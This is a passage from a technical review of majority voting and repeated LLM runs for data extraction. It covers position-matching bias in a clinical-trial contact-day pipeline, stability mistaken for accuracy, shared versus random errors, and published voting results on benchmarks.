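$$P(\text{lower count} > x) = (1 - F(x))^2$$

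The median of position 1 is the value of $x$ at which this probability is one half. That requires $F(x) = 1 - 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.293$, which for a normal distribution puts $x$ 0.545 standard deviations below the mean. The median is therefore $50 - 0.545 \times 4 \approx 47.8$ days for position 1 and, by symmetry, about 52.2 days for position 2.

Adding runs only brings the two medians closer to 47.8 and 52.2. The model's errors in this example were random, but the matching rule made them systematic, producing a difference of 4.4 days between identical arms. Vinjamuri and colleagues regard differences of less than 3 days over a year as unlikely to matter clinically, so a 4.4-day difference would count as real.

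The same calculation for arms that do differ gives the following:

| True difference between the arms (days) | Difference after matching by position, with very many runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 8.2 |
| 12 | 12.0 |

After sorting, equal arms and arms that differ by 2 days give almost the same result. The bias is small once the true difference reaches about two standard deviations. Sorting also makes the output look less variable than it is. When the arms are equal, the counts at each position have a standard deviation of 3.3 days, compared with 4 days for the counts in each arm.

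I would not expect this to have distorted the TimeTox dataset much as a whole.

In the swap check, 88% of the groups had a single arm, and most arms got the same count in every run. The median also gives some protection. When two equal arms usually get exactly the right count, position 1 ends up too low only if each arm's count is too low in more than 29% of runs. An average over both arms also barely changes, because the two counts in a run have the same total in any order. The harm falls on comparisons between arms of the same type whose counts vary between runs. These include trials of a new treatment against an existing one, because the program files active comparators under "intervention".

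Statisticians call this problem label switching. It arises when a program repeatedly estimates the properties of several hidden groups in a dataset and numbers the groups arbitrarily each time. In *label.switching*, Papastamoulis (2015) describes ordering the groups by one estimated value as the simplest remedy, but says that it works well only if that value separates the groups, which it rarely does. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) says that ordering two groups by size biases the estimates if the sizes are nearly equal.

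A better rule would match arms on information other than the count, such as drugs, doses and visit patterns. *HUGO-CS* (2026), which presents a dataset of experiments with cold spray (a way of depositing metal powder), compares an LLM's records with hand-made ones by scoring the similarity of every possible pair across all fields. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For TimeTox, the 12-month count should carry little or no weight in that score, or some of the bias would return. Ferguson and colleagues instead have an LLM pair the records by meaning and list those without a match, so that a missing record does not displace the others. Fixing a numbered list of arms before the first run and asking every run to fill in the counts would be simpler still. Any mistake in the list would then affect every run, but a person can check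 a list of two or three arms quickly.

### Agreement reported as accuracy

Vinjamuri and colleagues measured agreement by the interquartile range of the 12-month counts, which is the upper quartile minus the lower quartile. Their worked examples imply a quartile method that, with three runs, makes this the highest count minus the lowest. Across the 644 protocols, the interquartile range was zero for 82.0% of arms and at most 3 days for 95.3%.

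The paper calls the second figure "clinically acceptable accuracy", although the team calculated it without correct answers to compare against, and had none for real protocols. Two people with clinical research experience had tried to count contact days by hand but could not reach acceptable agreement, even after several meetings to align their methods. The team therefore wrote a program that generated 20 artificial schedules with known answers. Each schedule had two arms with six time points per arm, giving 240 comparisons.

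On those schedules, "clinically acceptable accuracy" means that a count is within 3 days of the truth. The pipeline, which was very stable on real protocols, achieved this in only 41.5% of comparisons. It was off by 9.0 days on average, overcounting in 65.4% of comparisons and undercounting in 34.2%. The paper's conclusion presents the 41.5% as having "translated to" 95.3% in production, but the 95.3% measures stability, not accuracy.

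The two figures also cover different time points. The 95.3% covers only 12-month counts, while the 41.5% pools all six time points, including screening. The average error was 1.6 days at screening and 16.3 days at 12 months. The schedules were artificial, and accuracy on real protocols could be higher or lower. Vinjamuri and colleagues made only informal spot checks on real protocols.

Even the 95.3% stability figure is hard to interpret. It covers 2,649 arms, but the final dataset has 1,288, exactly two per protocol, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the stability analysis treated differently worded names as different arms, some of those arms would have only one count and no other count to compare it with, and the figure would be too high.

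### The pipeline that was accurate but unstable

The team had also built a two-stage pipeline. The model first extracts the structure of the schedule, such as the cycle length, the visit days in each cycle and the length of treatment. It then receives that structure together with the file and does the counting. On the artificial schedules, every count was within 3 days of the truth, 29.2% were exactly right, and the average error was 0.81 days.

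On real protocols, the two-stage pipeline's counts varied widely. Five runs on one arm gave 94, 473, 473, 540 and 543 days, while the single-pass pipeline gave 99, 105, 106, 106 and 106. Vinjamuri and colleagues explain that real schedules have ambiguous headings, footnotes and multi-page tables, so a small misreading in the first stage can become a large error in the second. They chose the single-pass pipeline for the full dataset.

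The explanation is plausible, but the comparison used only five real protocols, and the paper reports the counts for just two arms. Four of the five counts above are impossible because a year has 365 days, and a simple limit would have caught them. *HUGO-CS* uses such limits to send physically implausible values to a person. The second stage is mostly arithmetic, which ordinary code could do without random error, as the team's program did when it calculated the correct answers for the artificial schedules. Misreadings in the first stage would remain but would be easier to find.

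For the other arm, the two-stage pipeline gave 27 days once and 53 days four times, while the single-pass pipeline gave 8 days in all five runs. The medians are 45 days apart, so at least one of them is wrong by 22 days or more. The single-pass pipeline's greater stability on this arm is not evidence that 8 is closer to the truth than 53.

A labelled sample of real protocols would settle such cases. Counting by hand may be more feasible than the failed attempt suggests, since *Time Burdens for Participants With Advanced Cancer in Phase I Trials* reports planned visit days for 71 trials with published assessment schedules. Even a few dozen protocols on which experts had resolved their disagreements would show which pipeline comes closer to the experts' counts.

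### Whether a steady error cancels

Vinjamuri and colleagues acknowledge that their consensus cannot correct an error that is in the same direction in every run. They argue that most research questions involve comparisons, such as whether immunotherapy takes more of patients' time than chemotherapy. If the pipeline always counts a few days too many, the excess disappears when one count is subtracted from another. They also argue that large differences between runs would do more harm.

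For arms A and B with true counts $t_A$ and $t_B$ and systematic errors $b_A$ and $b_B$, the measured difference, leaving random error aside, is

$$(t_A + b_A) - (t_B + b_B) = (t_A - t_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

The last term vanishes only if both arms have the same error. Stability across runs does not guarantee this, because each arm can have a perfectly steady error that differs from the other's. The results on the artificial schedules suggest that the errors do differ:

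| Time point | Median error (days) | Comparisons with too many days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | −1.0 | 10.0% |
| 1 month | +2.0 | 77.5% |
| 3 months | +5.5 | 80.0% |
| 6 months | +10.0 | 75.0% |
| 9 months | +11.5 | 75.0% |
| 12 months | +11.5 | 75.0% |

The error changes sign after screening and grows as visits accumulate. It also depends on the schedule, averaging 12.8 days for schedules with three visit days per cycle, 7.1 with two and 7.3 with one. If chemotherapy arms have more visit days per cycle than immunotherapy arms, the pipeline will probably overcount days in the chemotherapy arms by more and exaggerate the difference between the two. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* points out that a single average bias is not meaningful when the error varies with the size of the measurement.

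At 12 months, the mean error was +14.0 days and the mean absolute error was 16.3 days. Given the 75% share of overcounts, this means the overcounts averaged about 20 days and the undercounts about 5. A comparison between an overcounted arm and an undercounted one would therefore be off by about 25 days on average.

Errors might still cancel between two arms of the same trial, which share a table and a cycle length. Each of the 20 artificial schedules has an intervention arm and a control arm with known counts, so subtracting one arm's error from the other's would show how much error remains. The paper does not report this difference.

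The median overcount in the TimeTox test, 11.5 days, is also large enough to matter. In a trial of the cancer drug cetuximab, Gupta and colleagues found a median of 28 contact days with the drug and 10 without it, a difference of 18 days. Their figures cover actual care until death, including unplanned visits, so the comparison is only rough. *Withstanding the test of time for patients in oncology clinical trials* (Zhuo and Banerjee, 2026) discusses an analysis of phase II trials in which patients spent a median of 2 days a month on research-related activities. At that rate, 11.5 days is nearly six months of these activities.

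Gupta and colleagues defend one of their own assumptions in a similar way. When a form gave no date for an outpatient visit, they counted the visit as a separate day, and they argue that this should not affect comparisons because they did the same in both arms. But an arm with more visits can also have more undated ones, so the rule can add more days to that arm.

A simulation by Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, shows how much labeling errors can distort an estimated drug effect. An LLM reads the records of 10,000 patients to identify who had a side effect. The true effect of the drug on the risk, measured as a regression coefficient, is 1.0. Labels that are wrong at random 15% of the time reduce the estimate to about 0.62. Labels that are 93.6% accurate reduce it further, to 0.37, if they miss 25% of side effects among treated patients but only 1% in the comparison group. When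 most of the misses are in the comparison group instead, the estimate rises to 1.43. If every run missed the same side effects in the second and third cases, voting would help only in the first. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) likewise warns that errors related to the variables under study can bias a result in any direction and even reverse its sign.

Variation between runs is therefore unlikely to do more harm than bias in comparisons across hundreds of protocols. Suppose an analysis compares 100 immunotherapy arms with 100 chemotherapy arms, and each count has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 days. That error adds a standard error of only about 1.4 days to the difference between the two averages. If the pipeline overcounts chemotherapy arms by 5 days more than immunotherapy arms, all 5 days remain in that difference. Variation matters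 more to a reader interested in one trial, because a count that might be 30 or 90 is of little use.

### Cost, and three runs against five

Each extraction run took about 4 minutes per protocol, so three runs on 644 protocols would take about 128 hours one after another, and less in parallel. Preparing the shortened files took another 2 to 3 minutes per protocol. Vinjamuri and colleagues put the total cost at well under $100, or less than 16 cents per protocol.

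They chose three runs as a compromise between stability and cost. They say five runs would cost 67% more and improve stability only marginally. As evidence, they cite the share of arms with an interquartile range of at most 3 days, which was 95.3% with three runs and 93.7% with five. Taken alone, these figures suggest no improvement from the extra runs. However, the three-run figure comes from all 644 protocols and the five-run figure from only 100, so a difference between the sets of protocols could account for the gap.

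Even on the same protocols, these percentages could not show what two more runs add. The interquartile range measures how much single runs vary, and adding runs does not reduce that variation. A range of zero even becomes harder to reach, because five counts have to agree instead of three. Extra runs can improve the median, but neither percentage measures that.

The team could have tested stability better with the data it already had. The five runs on 100 protocols contain ten different sets of three runs, so it could have checked how often the median of three differs from the median of all five. It could also have run the pipeline five times on the 20 artificial schedules to see whether the extra runs bring the count closer to the truth and how much of the overcount remains after taking the median. At the same speed, those 100 runs would take about seven hours.

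## What voting does to one question and to a whole dataset

As Condorcet showed, more votes on a yes-or-no question help if a single run is right more than half the time and hurt if it is right less often than that. Real datasets contain questions of both kinds, so overall accuracy can rise, stay flat or fall as the number of runs grows.

### One yes-or-no question

Suppose a program has to extract from a judgment whether the court reduced the penalty, and each run gets this right with probability $q$. A majority of three is right if all three runs are right, or if exactly two are and any one of the three is wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives the formula used earlier for the proof judges:

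$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

For any odd number of runs $K$, the same reasoning gives

$$P_K(q) = \sum_{k=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{K-k}$$

where $\binom{K}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which $k$ of the $K$ runs are right.

| Chance that one run is right | 3 runs | 5 runs | 9 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.40 | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
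| 0.60 | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.80 | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |

In every column, the entries for 0.2 and 0.8 add up to 100%, as do those for 0.4 and 0.6. Voting therefore lowers the percentage for a question at 0.2 by exactly as much as it raises the percentage for a question at 0.8.

Going from one run to a majority vote of three changes the chance of a correct answer by $q(1-q)(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the chance that a single run is correct. The gain peaks at 9.6 percentage points when $q$ is about 0.79 and shrinks toward zero as $q$ approaches 0.5 or 1. Accuracy can rise by at most 5 points when $q$ is 0.95, and it rises very slowly with more runs when $q$ is 0.51, where even a majority of 101 runs would be right only about 58% of the time.

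Adding one more run to an odd number of runs doesn't improve accuracy here. If two runs agree, the second changes nothing, and if they split, a coin toss has to decide. Two runs are therefore exactly as accurate as one, four are as accurate as three, and so on.

### More than two possible answers

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes, so single-run accuracy alone no longer determines whether voting helps. If each run extracts the right penalty from a judgment with probability 0.4, the result of the vote depends on how the remaining 0.6 is divided among wrong figures. The table assumes a plurality vote with ties broken at random.

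| Wrong answers | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | Very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong figure with probability 0.6 | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Three wrong figures with probability 0.2 each | 40.0% | 44.8% | 50.9% | 100% |

Whether voting raises or lowers accuracy on a question depends on the *vote margin*, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. If the right answer has a probability of 40%, the margin is −0.2 when one wrong answer has the remaining 60% and +0.2 when three wrong answers split it equally.

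Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, show that plurality voting converges exponentially fast on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is right. Let $u$ be the probability of the right answer, $v$ that of the most likely wrong answer, $m$ the number of possible answers and $b$ the number of runs. If $u$ is larger than $v$, then

$$P(\text{vote is wrong}) \le (m-1)\,e^{-bs}, \qquad s = -\ln\!\left(1 - (\sqrt{u}-\sqrt{v})^2\right)$$

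If a wrong answer is the most likely one, the chance that the right answer wins is at most $e^{-bs}$, so it also shrinks exponentially.

An exponential decrease in error can still be slow. If the right answer has probability 0.4 and three wrong ones have 0.2 each, $s$ is about 0.035, and the formula needs 118 runs to guarantee an error below 5%. If the right answer has probability 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.2 each, 33 runs are enough. The formula gives an upper limit on the error, and the actual error is lower.

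Li and Long also counted votes on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. They ran two small models nine times on each problem.

| Outcome of nine votes | gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer led | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| Tie for the lead | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| A wrong answer led, though the right one appeared | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| The right answer never appeared | 21.8% | 20.6% |

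A wrong answer won the vote on 28.4% of problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen. On most of these problems, none of the nine runs gave the right answer, so no way of counting the votes could have produced it. On the 6.6% where the right answer appeared but lost, chance may explain some of the losses, since nine votes give only a rough idea of which answer the model gives most often. The test also cut off every run at 1,024 tokens, which may be why some right answers never appeared.

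Losses can be even more common on harder questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It reports that majority voting backfired on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen models and 65.7% for Llama models. Llama's single-run accuracy was close to that of random guessing. The most frequent answer from a model that weak is often wrong, so these results provide little evidence about stronger models.

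### Datasets with the same accuracy

A dataset's accuracy after voting is the average of the majority formula over its items. Three invented datasets of yes-or-no items, all with a single-run accuracy of 72.5%, show how much the mix of items matters:

| Dataset | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 9 runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every item has probability 0.725 | 72.5% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 92.9% | 100% |
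| Mixed: 70% of items have 0.95, 30% have 0.2 | 72.5% | 72.6% | 71.7% | 70.6% | 70% |
| Fixed: 72.5% of items are always right, the rest always wrong | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

In the mixed dataset, voting over three runs raises accuracy on the easy items from 95% to 99.3%, which adds 3.0 points to the total. It also lowers accuracy on the hard items from 20% to 10.4%, which subtracts 2.9 points. Going from three runs to five adds 0.4 points to the total from the easy items, which are already almost perfect, and subtracts 1.4 points from the hard ones. With very many runs, voting gets every easy item right and every hard item wrong.

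Calculating from the 72.5% average alone would ignore between-run correlation and predict the results in the uniform row. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, warns against the same mistake.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that the accuracy of majority voting "improves monotonically" with the number of runs. That is true of a yes-or-no item with $q$ above one half, but the mixed dataset shows that it isn't true in general. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out which accuracy curves are possible for yes-or-no decisions. An initial gain can turn into a loss, or the reverse. Items at $q$ and items at $1-q$ cancel each other at every number of runs, so only the surplus on one side affects the curve. For example, a dataset with equal numbers of items at 0.9 and 0.1 would stay at 50% accuracy for any number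 of runs.

### A test that needs two runs

Telling the three datasets apart requires scoring at least two runs on a labelled sample. Exactly one of two runs would be right on 40% of items in the uniform dataset, 16% in the mixed dataset and none in the fixed one. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), Liu uses this observation to build a test of whether voting will help.

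Let $R$ be the share of items that both runs get right, $S$ the share on which they split and $W$ the share that both get wrong. A third vote matters only where the first two split. If $r$ is the probability that the third run is right on those items, then

$$\text{accuracy of one run} = R + \frac{S}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy of three votes} = R + S\,r$$

Three votes therefore beat one run exactly when $r$ is above one half. Two runs do not reveal $r$, but they do limit it:

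$$\frac{S/2}{S/2 + W} \;\le\; r \;\le\; \frac{R}{R + S/2}$$

The left side is the chance that a run is right when another run on the same item was wrong, and the right side is the chance when the other run was right. A wrong run suggests that the item is hard and a right run suggests that it is easy, so after one of each, the chance that a third run is right lies between the two.

The left side exceeds one half when $S > 2W$. So three votes are guaranteed to help if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none.

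Suppose two runs over 1,000 labelled fields are both right on 780, split on 160 and both wrong on 60. A single run is then right on 86% of the fields on average. A majority vote over three runs must be more accurate than that, because the split fields are more than twice as many as the fields both runs got wrong. The third run is right on between 57.1% (80 of 140) and 90.7% (780 of 860) of the split fields, so the vote's accuracy is between 87.1% and 92.5%.

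These limits treat the counts as exact, but counts from a sample of 1,000 vary by chance. The number of split pairs exceeds the threshold by 40, with a standard error of about 20, so the guarantee only just holds at the usual 95% confidence level. Liu's method accounts for this uncertainty and gives wider limits.

The two counts are much less useful for predicting accuracy over large numbers of runs. By Liu's formula for the limit, unlimited votes could bring the accuracy in this example anywhere between 76.2% and 100%. The low end would occur if about 24% of the fields had a probability of being correct just under one half. Voting over three runs would barely lower accuracy on those fields, but voting over a very large number of runs would get all of them wrong.

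The screening study described earlier is a less favorable case. GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 records twice, and the published counts imply that both runs were right on 790, split on 94 and both wrong on 247. A gain from voting would be guaranteed only if the runs had split on more than 494 records. A single run was right on 74.0% of records on average, and a majority of three could be right on anywhere from 71.2% to 77.7%, so a third run could have helped or hurt.

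The test assumes that each run samples a new answer. If a provider stored the first answer and kept returning it, every pair would agree and voting would look useless. Liu did this deliberately on 128 math problems, and the forecast was off by up to 0.78 points. With more than two possible answers, the lower limit still applies to a plurality vote, because a right answer with a majority also has a plurality. The upper limit does not apply, because a right answer can win with fewer than half the votes.

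Liu ran Qwen3-14B nine times on each of 496 GSM8K problems. A single run was right 91.9% of the time. The right answer won a strict majority of the nine votes on 92.7% of problems and a plurality vote on 93.3%.

### Yes-or-no results for three small models

Liu applied the test to two yes-or-no tasks. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Three small open models answered 8,192 examples of each, five times at each of three temperatures. A between-run correlation of 1 means that every item is either always right or always wrong. The table shows results at the lowest and highest temperatures.

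| Task | Model | Temperature | One run | Between-run correlation | Gain from five votes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.2 | 80.7% | 0.88 | +0.08 |
| QNLI | Llama 3.1-8B | 2.0 | 75.5% | 0.42 | +2.47 |
| QNLI | Phi-4-mini | 0.2 | 83.0% | 0.87 | +0.08 |
| QNLI | Phi-4-mini | 2.0 | 80.2% | 0.52 | +1.98 |
| QNLI | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 84.2% | 0.98 | −0.03 |
| QNLI | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 83.9% | 0.87 | +0.14 |
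| QQP | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.2 | 65.3% | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| QQP | Llama 3.1-8B | 2.0 | 60.2% | 0.23 | +2.57 |
| QQP | Phi-4-mini | 0.2 | 70.6% | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| QQP | Phi-4-mini | 2.0 | 71.0% | 0.70 | +0.32 |
| QQP | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 81.2% | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| QQP | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 80.9% | 0.86 | +0.04 |

Five votes improved accuracy by about 2 points or more only where the correlation was low. Qwen, the most accurate model on both tasks, gained almost nothing. At a temperature of 0.2 on QNLI, its first two runs were both wrong on 1,272 examples and disagreed on only 51. Since a third vote matters only when the first two disagree, three votes could have changed Qwen's accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

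A large gain from voting does not justify a high temperature. Raising Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2 increased its gain on both tasks but lowered its single-run accuracy by more. Even after five votes, Llama at temperature 2 was between 2 and 3 points less accurate than a single run at 0.2. This differs from the math results of Li, Zhang and colleagues in the first section, where higher temperatures made a vote over very many runs more accurate. One possible reason is that wrong numbers can scatter over many values, whereas all wrong votes on a yes-or-no question go to the same answer.

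Voting also reversed the ranking of two settings. On QNLI, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2 was 0.86 points behind Llama at temperature 0.2 with one run and 1.04 points ahead with five votes. Liu concludes that one should compare models at the number of votes one plans to use. This is sound advice, but neither setting was the best choice here, because a single run of Phi-4-mini at temperature 0.2 was right about 83% of the time, slightly more often than five votes at temperature 2.

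To check the guarantee, Liu chose two more settings in advance, both at temperature 2, and tested each on 6,144 new draws. In one, Llama judged longer pairs of questions from QQP. In the other, Phi-4-mini answered QNLI questions, with the prompt wording chosen at random for each run.

| Setting | Split pairs | Pairs with both wrong | Guaranteed gain from three votes (points) | Observed gain (points) |
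|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, longer QQP pairs | 2,310 | 966 | 0.70 | 3.22 |
| Phi-4-mini, random QNLI wording | 1,770 | 709 | 0.72 | 4.65 |

The observed gains come from a third run on 1,024 of the draws and are well above the guaranteed minimum. But Phi-4-mini's gain is measured from a low starting point. Three votes with random wording were right on 81.2% of those 1,024 draws, while a single run with the plain, direct question was right 84.3% of the time.

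### Gains and losses in other studies

An overall gain in accuracy can hide losses on many individual questions. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a single answer at temperature zero with a plurality vote over five answers at temperature 0.7. It tested two very small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, on 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500. It also tested versions of the models compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

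| Model | Problems | One answer | Five votes | Turned from wrong to right | Turned from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen, compressed | GSM8K | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemma | GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma, compressed | GSM8K | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen | MATH-500 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, compressed | MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
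| Gemma | MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemma, compressed | MATH-500 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

Voting turned between 3% and 10.5% of the answers from right to wrong. In one of the eight tests, 14 problems got worse and only 8 got better. This is weak evidence that voting does harm, because if both changes were equally likely, a gap at least that large would occur more than a quarter of the time.

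Some right answers became wrong for reasons other than voting, because the single answer and the five votes used different temperatures and some answers would change between any two samples. Still, the harmful cases are consistent with a thin or negative vote margin. In 80–90% of them, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. In 42–67%, depending on the model, the right answer was among the five and lost.

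Yang and colleagues infer that drawing more answers is not the obvious remedy. That holds when the model's most likely answer is wrong. But two votes out of five are a poor estimate of the most likely answer, so some of these losses were probably due to chance, and more runs would correct them. The study's single set of five votes per problem is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

In *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from voting when larger models did classification. The models read abstracts of biomedical articles and had two tasks. One was to tell articles that at least three experts had recommended from articles that none had. The other was to predict whether an expert had rated a recommended article "Good", "Very Good" or "Exceptional". Eight models, including GPT-5, each used four kinds of prompt, for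 32 configurations per task. Each configuration ran ten times on 100 articles at a temperature of zero, or the nearest equivalent.

| Task | Vote better than a single run | Same | Worse | Average agreement between runs (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 6 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 0.885 |
| Rating | 8 of 32 | 15 of 32 | 9 of 32 | 0.760 |

Fleiss' kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The average gain from voting was below 0.3 points on both tasks, and Wu and colleagues used single runs for the rest of their study.

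The largest gains were 6 points for GPT-5 on one recommendation prompt and 8 points for DeepSeek V3.1 on one rating prompt. Luck probably explains part of these gains, because they are measured against the accuracy of one particular run rather than the average of the ten. Many of the other differences amount to a single article out of 100.

DeepSeek V3.1's results also show that disagreement between runs makes a gain from voting possible but doesn't guarantee one. On the rating prompt where voting gained 8 points, the runs agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.29. With a prompt that gave no examples, they agreed even less (0.26), and voting changed nothing. No configuration was right more than half the time on the rating task, so the model's most likely rating must have been wrong for many articles, and extra votes on those articles could only make the result worse.

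Three runs did help LLM judges in Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), *Rating Roulette*. Three open models judged whether each summary was consistent with its article. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing would score 50%. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between runs on the same scale as kappa.

| Judge | Agreement between runs (alpha) | Single run, on average | Majority of three | Sampling turned off |
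|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The vote beat the average run by 1.2 to 2.5 points, with the smallest gain for Qwen3-32B, the most consistent judge. Turning off sampling removed the disagreement between runs, but accuracy was slightly lower than in the average sampled run. Among Grayzel's proof judges, described earlier, a majority vote over three runs helped two judges but not the third.

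### Why less varied models gain less

The variation between a model's runs limits how much voting can improve its accuracy. Voting over three runs can change accuracy by at most half the share of items on which two runs disagree, so a model whose runs almost always agree can gain almost nothing. *Diversity Matters* (2026) measured this relationship in seven models that answer questions about images, with 16 answers per question on six datasets. The more a model's answers depended on one another, the less voting improved its accuracy. Smaller models gained more, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gained very little.

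Much of the loss of variety comes from the training that teaches a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to follow instructions and reason well. In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), Yang, Li and Holtzman measured how many plausible next tokens a model has on average as it writes. For the Llama models they tested, this training reduced the number by a factor of two to five. At the beginning of an answer, the drop could be as large as from 12 to 1.2. The number also tends to fall as the text gets longer, so a model that reasons at length has few plausible continuations left when it answers, which makes the answer more stable.

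A model whose answers vary less may gain little from voting, either because it makes fewer random errors or because it repeats the same errors in every run.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares versions of Olmo 3, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters, using 16 answers per question. On GSM8K, the base model got 56% of single attempts right, and the version trained to reason step by step got 93% right. But both versions produced at least one right answer in 16 attempts on 94–97% of the problems, so the reasoning version could mostly solve the same problems, but more reliably. Voting over the 16 answers improved the base model's result by 24% and the reasoning version's by only 0.4%.

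On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting made all the versions worse. One would expect this if the model's most likely answer is often a popular false belief.

When Karouzos and colleagues switched off the written reasoning in the reasoning versions of Olmo 3, accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 points on harder geometry problems, but the final answers stayed about as similar to one another as before. They conclude that the loss of variety is part of what the model learned. A user therefore cannot get more varied votes simply by asking such a model to answer without reasoning.

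*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested voting with stronger models on multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test. On 1,037 questions, a single run was right 98.8% of the time for GPT-5, 98.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 97.9% for Claude Opus 4. Voting over five runs raised the accuracy of such models by less than 2 points. All five runs gave the same answer on 89–95% of questions, and when a model was wrong, it typically gave the same wrong answer all five times.

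These models date from 2025, and most published measurements of plain voting cover models of that age or older. Models released in 2026 are more accurate, so voting can improve their scores even less on tests like this one. There is less evidence for harder tasks. In the peer-review study, GPT-5 was right on 67–73% of recommendations and 40–50% of ratings, and voting over ten runs raised its accuracy by an average of 0.6 points across its eight configurations.

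## Averaging numerical answers: the error that remains

A numerical consensus can move closer to the true value without reaching it, whereas a vote on a category is either right or wrong. How close the consensus gets depends on how much of the error the runs share.

### Three parts of an error

In the formula from the first section, a run's answer is the truth plus a systematic error plus a random error. Over a whole dataset, the systematic error has two parts of its own. If $x_{jk}$ is the answer of run $k$ on item $j$ and $t_j$ is the true value, then

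$$x_{jk} - t_j = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

The overall bias $\mu$ is the model's average error over all items. The item-level error $c_j$ is the further error that every run makes on item $j$, and it averages to zero over the items. The last term, $u_{jk}$, is the random error. A model that skips footnotes might miss two legal references in the average judgment and four more in a judgment with many footnotes. Then $\mu$ is −2 and that judgment's $c_j$ is −4.

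Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, use this decomposition to work out which errors a consensus can remove. A consensus rule acts only on the random errors if adding a constant to every answer adds the same constant to the consensus. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean (which drops the most extreme answers before averaging) all have this property. Suppose a trial arm has 50 contact days, every run shares an error of +7, and five runs have random errors of −4, −1, 0, 2 and 8. The runs then answer 53, 56, 57, 59 and 65, and the median is 57, which still contains the full shared error.

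| | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors alone | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Answers: 53, 56, 57, 59, 65 | 58 | 57 | 57.3 |
| Error of the consensus | 8 | 7 | 7.3 |

Each rule reduces the random errors in its own way, and each leaves the 7 days in place.

For the mean, the expected squared error follows in a few steps. Let $A$ be the variance of $c_j$ over the items and $B$ the average variance of the random errors within an item. The error of a mean of $N$ runs is $\mu + c_j + \bar{u}_j$, where $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of the $N$ random errors. Squaring this sum gives three squares and some cross products. The cross products average to zero because $c_j$ and $\bar{u}_j$ do. The runs are independent once the item is given, so the variance of $\bar{u}_j$ is the variance of one random error divided by $N$. Therefore

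$$\text{expected squared error} = \mu^2 + A + \frac{B}{N}$$

Averaging more runs shrinks only the random part of the error. The shared part is a fixed number for any single item. If the shared error is 7 days and the random errors have a standard deviation of 4 days, the root-mean-square error of the average of $N$ runs is $\sqrt{7^2 + 4^2/N}$ days.

| | 1 run | 3 runs | 9 runs | 30 runs | Very many |
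|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error of 7 days | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7 |
| No shared error | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

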